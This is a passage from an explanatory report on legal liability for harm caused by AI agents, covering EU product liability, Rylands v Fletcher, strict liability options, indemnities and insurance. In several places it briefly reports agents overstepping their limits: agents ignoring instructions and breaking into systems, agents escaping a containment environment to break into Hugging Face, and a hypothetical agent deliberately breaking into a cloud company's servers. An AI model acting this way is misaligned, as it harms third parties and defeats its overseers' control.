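That defence looks weak for most agents. Researchers already know that agents sometimes ignore instructions and break into systems, so a developer would struggle to call that tendency undiscoverable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular break-in. Discoveries made after release also count while the manufacturer can still update the product. If researchers publish a flaw six months after release, the defence probably fails for harm it causes in the seventh month. The defence could still cover a wholly new kind of failure, except in countries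 such as Finland that exclude it.

### Losses the directive does not reach

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain types of damage. These are death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination unless they accompany covered damage.

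| Loss in the invented cases | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' money paid to suppliers by mistake | No | Purely financial, even if the client is a sole trader |
| A client's corrupted accounts | No | Professional data |
| A sole trader's family photos, which the agent deletes while tidying files | Yes, unless a free backup exists | Private data |
| A client's medically recognised depression after the overpayments | Possibly | An injury, but the defect must have caused it |
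| Identity theft after Alice's agent exposed people's data | No | A privacy breach followed by financial loss |
| The cloud company's lost income | No | The claimant is a company |

Under the directive, the payment agent's clients would therefore recover nothing, whether they lost $10,800 or $2.25 million. The directive would not have covered PocketOS's deleted bookings either, because they were business data. This gap is serious because most agents work with money, messages and business records and rarely injure anyone.

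Banks are unlikely to fill this gap voluntarily. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these losses by easing the burden of proof in claims based on fault, including claims for money. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents, some of which happened during testing, before the product went on sale.

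European lawmakers disagree about reviving the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers. Lawmakers face a harder case when an agent empties a bank account but causes no physical damage.

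### *Rylands v Fletcher*

English judges created a form of strict liability in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. Under the rule, a person who brings something unusual onto their land, knowing that it is likely to do damage if it escapes, must pay for the damage if it does escape.

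Some members of IMDA's group saw the escaping water as a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour. The rule applies only to dangerous things, however, and other members hesitated to describe agents that way. Singapore's courts have applied the rule to activities such as hot works (welding and similar jobs that can start fires).

The analogy fits some agents much better than others. It nearly fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they got out of an environment meant to contain them. The hypothetical payment agent gets the amounts wrong while using access the firm gave it, so it never escapes from anything. Alice's agent is in between, because she deliberately sent it onto the internet but not into the cloud company's servers.

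Even where the analogy fits, the rule would seldom help the victim. In England it protects interests in land, so it would not cover stolen money or leaked data. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness but, since *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), must show that the type of damage was foreseeable. The victim would therefore still bear any loss of an unforeseeable kind.

US law has a similar category for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Herbosch cites a proposal by the legal scholar Renee Henson to extend it to AI. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The first condition fits cases where an agent causes harm despite reasonable care, but only if the harm is physical. The second is already hard to meet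 for office agents and becomes harder as more companies adopt them.

Herbosch prefers to adjust ordinary product law, partly by classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The classification matters because in much of the United States, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a design claim often depends on whether a safer reasonable design existed. Courts would still have to decide when training data is inadequate, and there is no settled measure for that.

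### Arguments for and against strict liability

The simplest argument for liability without fault is that victims get paid without first having to establish whether the model, the harness or the instructions failed. The companies argue about that among themselves afterwards.

Strict liability can also improve incentives. Under negligence, a provider that has met the standard of care has no legal reason to reduce the remaining risk, and a claimant has to identify a precaution the provider missed. A provider that must pay even when it took due care has reason to look for missed precautions itself. It also has reason to consider whether the agent should do a risky task at all, which courts rarely examine when they judge care.

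Liability without fault makes a claim easier to prove because the claimant no longer has to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Proof is still not easy, since the claimant must show that this agent caused the harm and, in a product case, that it was defective.

The main objection to strict liability for agents is that a company's exposure would be unlimited. IMDA's group noted that the activities and products traditionally subject to strict liability have a fairly clear scope, while harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably. A reservoir can flood only the land below it, but a booking assistant that leaks a cloud company's files could affect millions of people. Small companies might quit the market rather than accept that risk, leaving only companies large enough to absorb it.

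Users who don't pay for accidents may also stop taking care. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. But if a careless user harms a stranger, the stranger's claim against the manufacturer is not reduced, and the manufacturer has to pursue the user under national law, though few users could repay much.

Critics in the group also said that strict liability treats careful and careless developers identically. Both would pay for each accident their agents cause, but the careful developer would pay less in total because its agents cause fewer. In the earlier example of careless training, the careless developer would pay for ten break-ins per million tasks and a careful one for six. The objection is stronger for a company that sells only a few agents, because luck may affect its costs more than care does.

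### Middle options

IMDA's group considered several ways to narrow or replace strict liability. The table applies them to Alice's case, assuming that 10,000 people lose $2,000 each after the leak, or $20 million in total.

| Option | Effect in Alice's case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for high-risk uses only | None, if the law borrows the EU AI Act's list, which omits booking classes | The harm came from what the agent did, not its assigned task |
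| A cap on the total, say $5 million | Each person gets $500 | Large accidents leave the most people short |
| Liability only for those harmed directly | The cloud company recovers; its customers may not | Individuals may get less protection than companies |
| Strict liability only for agents sold to consumers | Covers this agent | Omits the bookkeeping firm's agent |
| One company pays first, then recovers from others | The agent's supplier pays all 10,000 | Fails if the supplier can't afford it |
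| Presumed fault, which the defendant can disprove | Helps only if somebody was careless | Leaves the original problem unsolved |

The last option is the most modest and probably the easiest to enact. It would help the many victims who were harmed by carelessness but can't prove it. But a company that can prove it took reasonable care would still owe nothing, so this option wouldn't help victims when nobody was careless.

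Having the supplier pay first seems the best starting point when an agent harms strangers. The supplier chose the agent's tools, profits from each sale, and can spread the cost over its customers. It can also pursue the model developer with far better evidence than any victim has. The law would need to require insurance or other security, since a right to payment from a bankrupt start-up is worth very little. Insurers may offer that cover only if liability is capped, but legislators should set the cap with a mass data leak in mind. Within the EU, a national cap could apply only to losses outside the Product Liability Directive, because the directive forbids caps on liability for the losses it covers.

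### Where legislators are heading

The EU has widened strict liability for physical harm and damage to private data, but has abandoned its proposal on fault-based liability. California's AB 316 removes one defence, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

Colorado has retreated further. In 2026, it removed the duty of care from its 2024 AI law, which had required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. This duty was never strict liability, and only the attorney general could have enforced it, so private claimants lost little. Ordinary negligence and discrimination law still apply. The change matters more to companies, which no longer have a statute describing the care expected of them and must again infer it from general law.

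Singapore has not decided whether to impose liability without fault for losses from AI. Its product liability rules are narrow and don't cover these losses, and IMDA's group warned against extending them without further study. The group also suggested faster dispute procedures for consumers, record-keeping duties, and separate rules for particular industries. Someone who has lost $2,000 could benefit more from a fast, cheap procedure than from a new theory of liability.

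### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can reallocate these losses by contract. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's loss, often regardless of whether the party making the promise was at fault. The hypothetical firm could ask its system provider to indemnify it for any payment that exceeds the purchase order. The contract should name that event, because if it covered only "defects", the parties could again dispute what counts as a defect.

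A standard indemnity may not cover this loss. The indemnities that large model developers offer business customers have mostly covered claims that the model's output infringes copyright. They would not reimburse the firm for an invoice that its agent overpaid.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use such a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, though companies can generally still divide the cost among themselves. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover compensation from a small software company whose component it builds into a product. A small toolmaker should ask for this term before its software goes into someone else's agent, since one large claim could bankrupt it.

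Insurance can cover losses that an indemnity doesn't, but general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so the firm would need professional liability cover for losses of its clients' money. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have also been able to add a standard exclusion for harm arising from generative AI to general liability policies, using form CG 40 47 from the Insurance Services Office. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product, cyber and technology policies together, checking the exclusions and which policy covers which loss.

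How the policy defines a claim can determine whether the firm receives anything. In the careful case, the agent makes 12 faulty payments and the final loss is $10,800, or $900 per payment. Suppose the firm bears the first $5,000 of each claim. The insurer then pays $5,800 if the 12 payments count as one claim, but nothing if each is a separate claim, because $900 is below $5,000. The firm should have the policy state that losses from one fault count as one claim.

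Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured. Alice's agent broke into the servers deliberately, in the sense that it weighed the decision in its written reasoning, but neither Alice nor the agent's supplier intended the break-in. The policy should state that only people's intentions count under this exclusion.

Insurers face the same problem as the provider with 500 customers. They can price independent faults from experience, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and they have no record from which to price a new kind of failure. They are therefore likely to cap their cover or exclude such events. The EU evidently has some doubts about the market, because its directive requires the European Commission to report by the end of 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.
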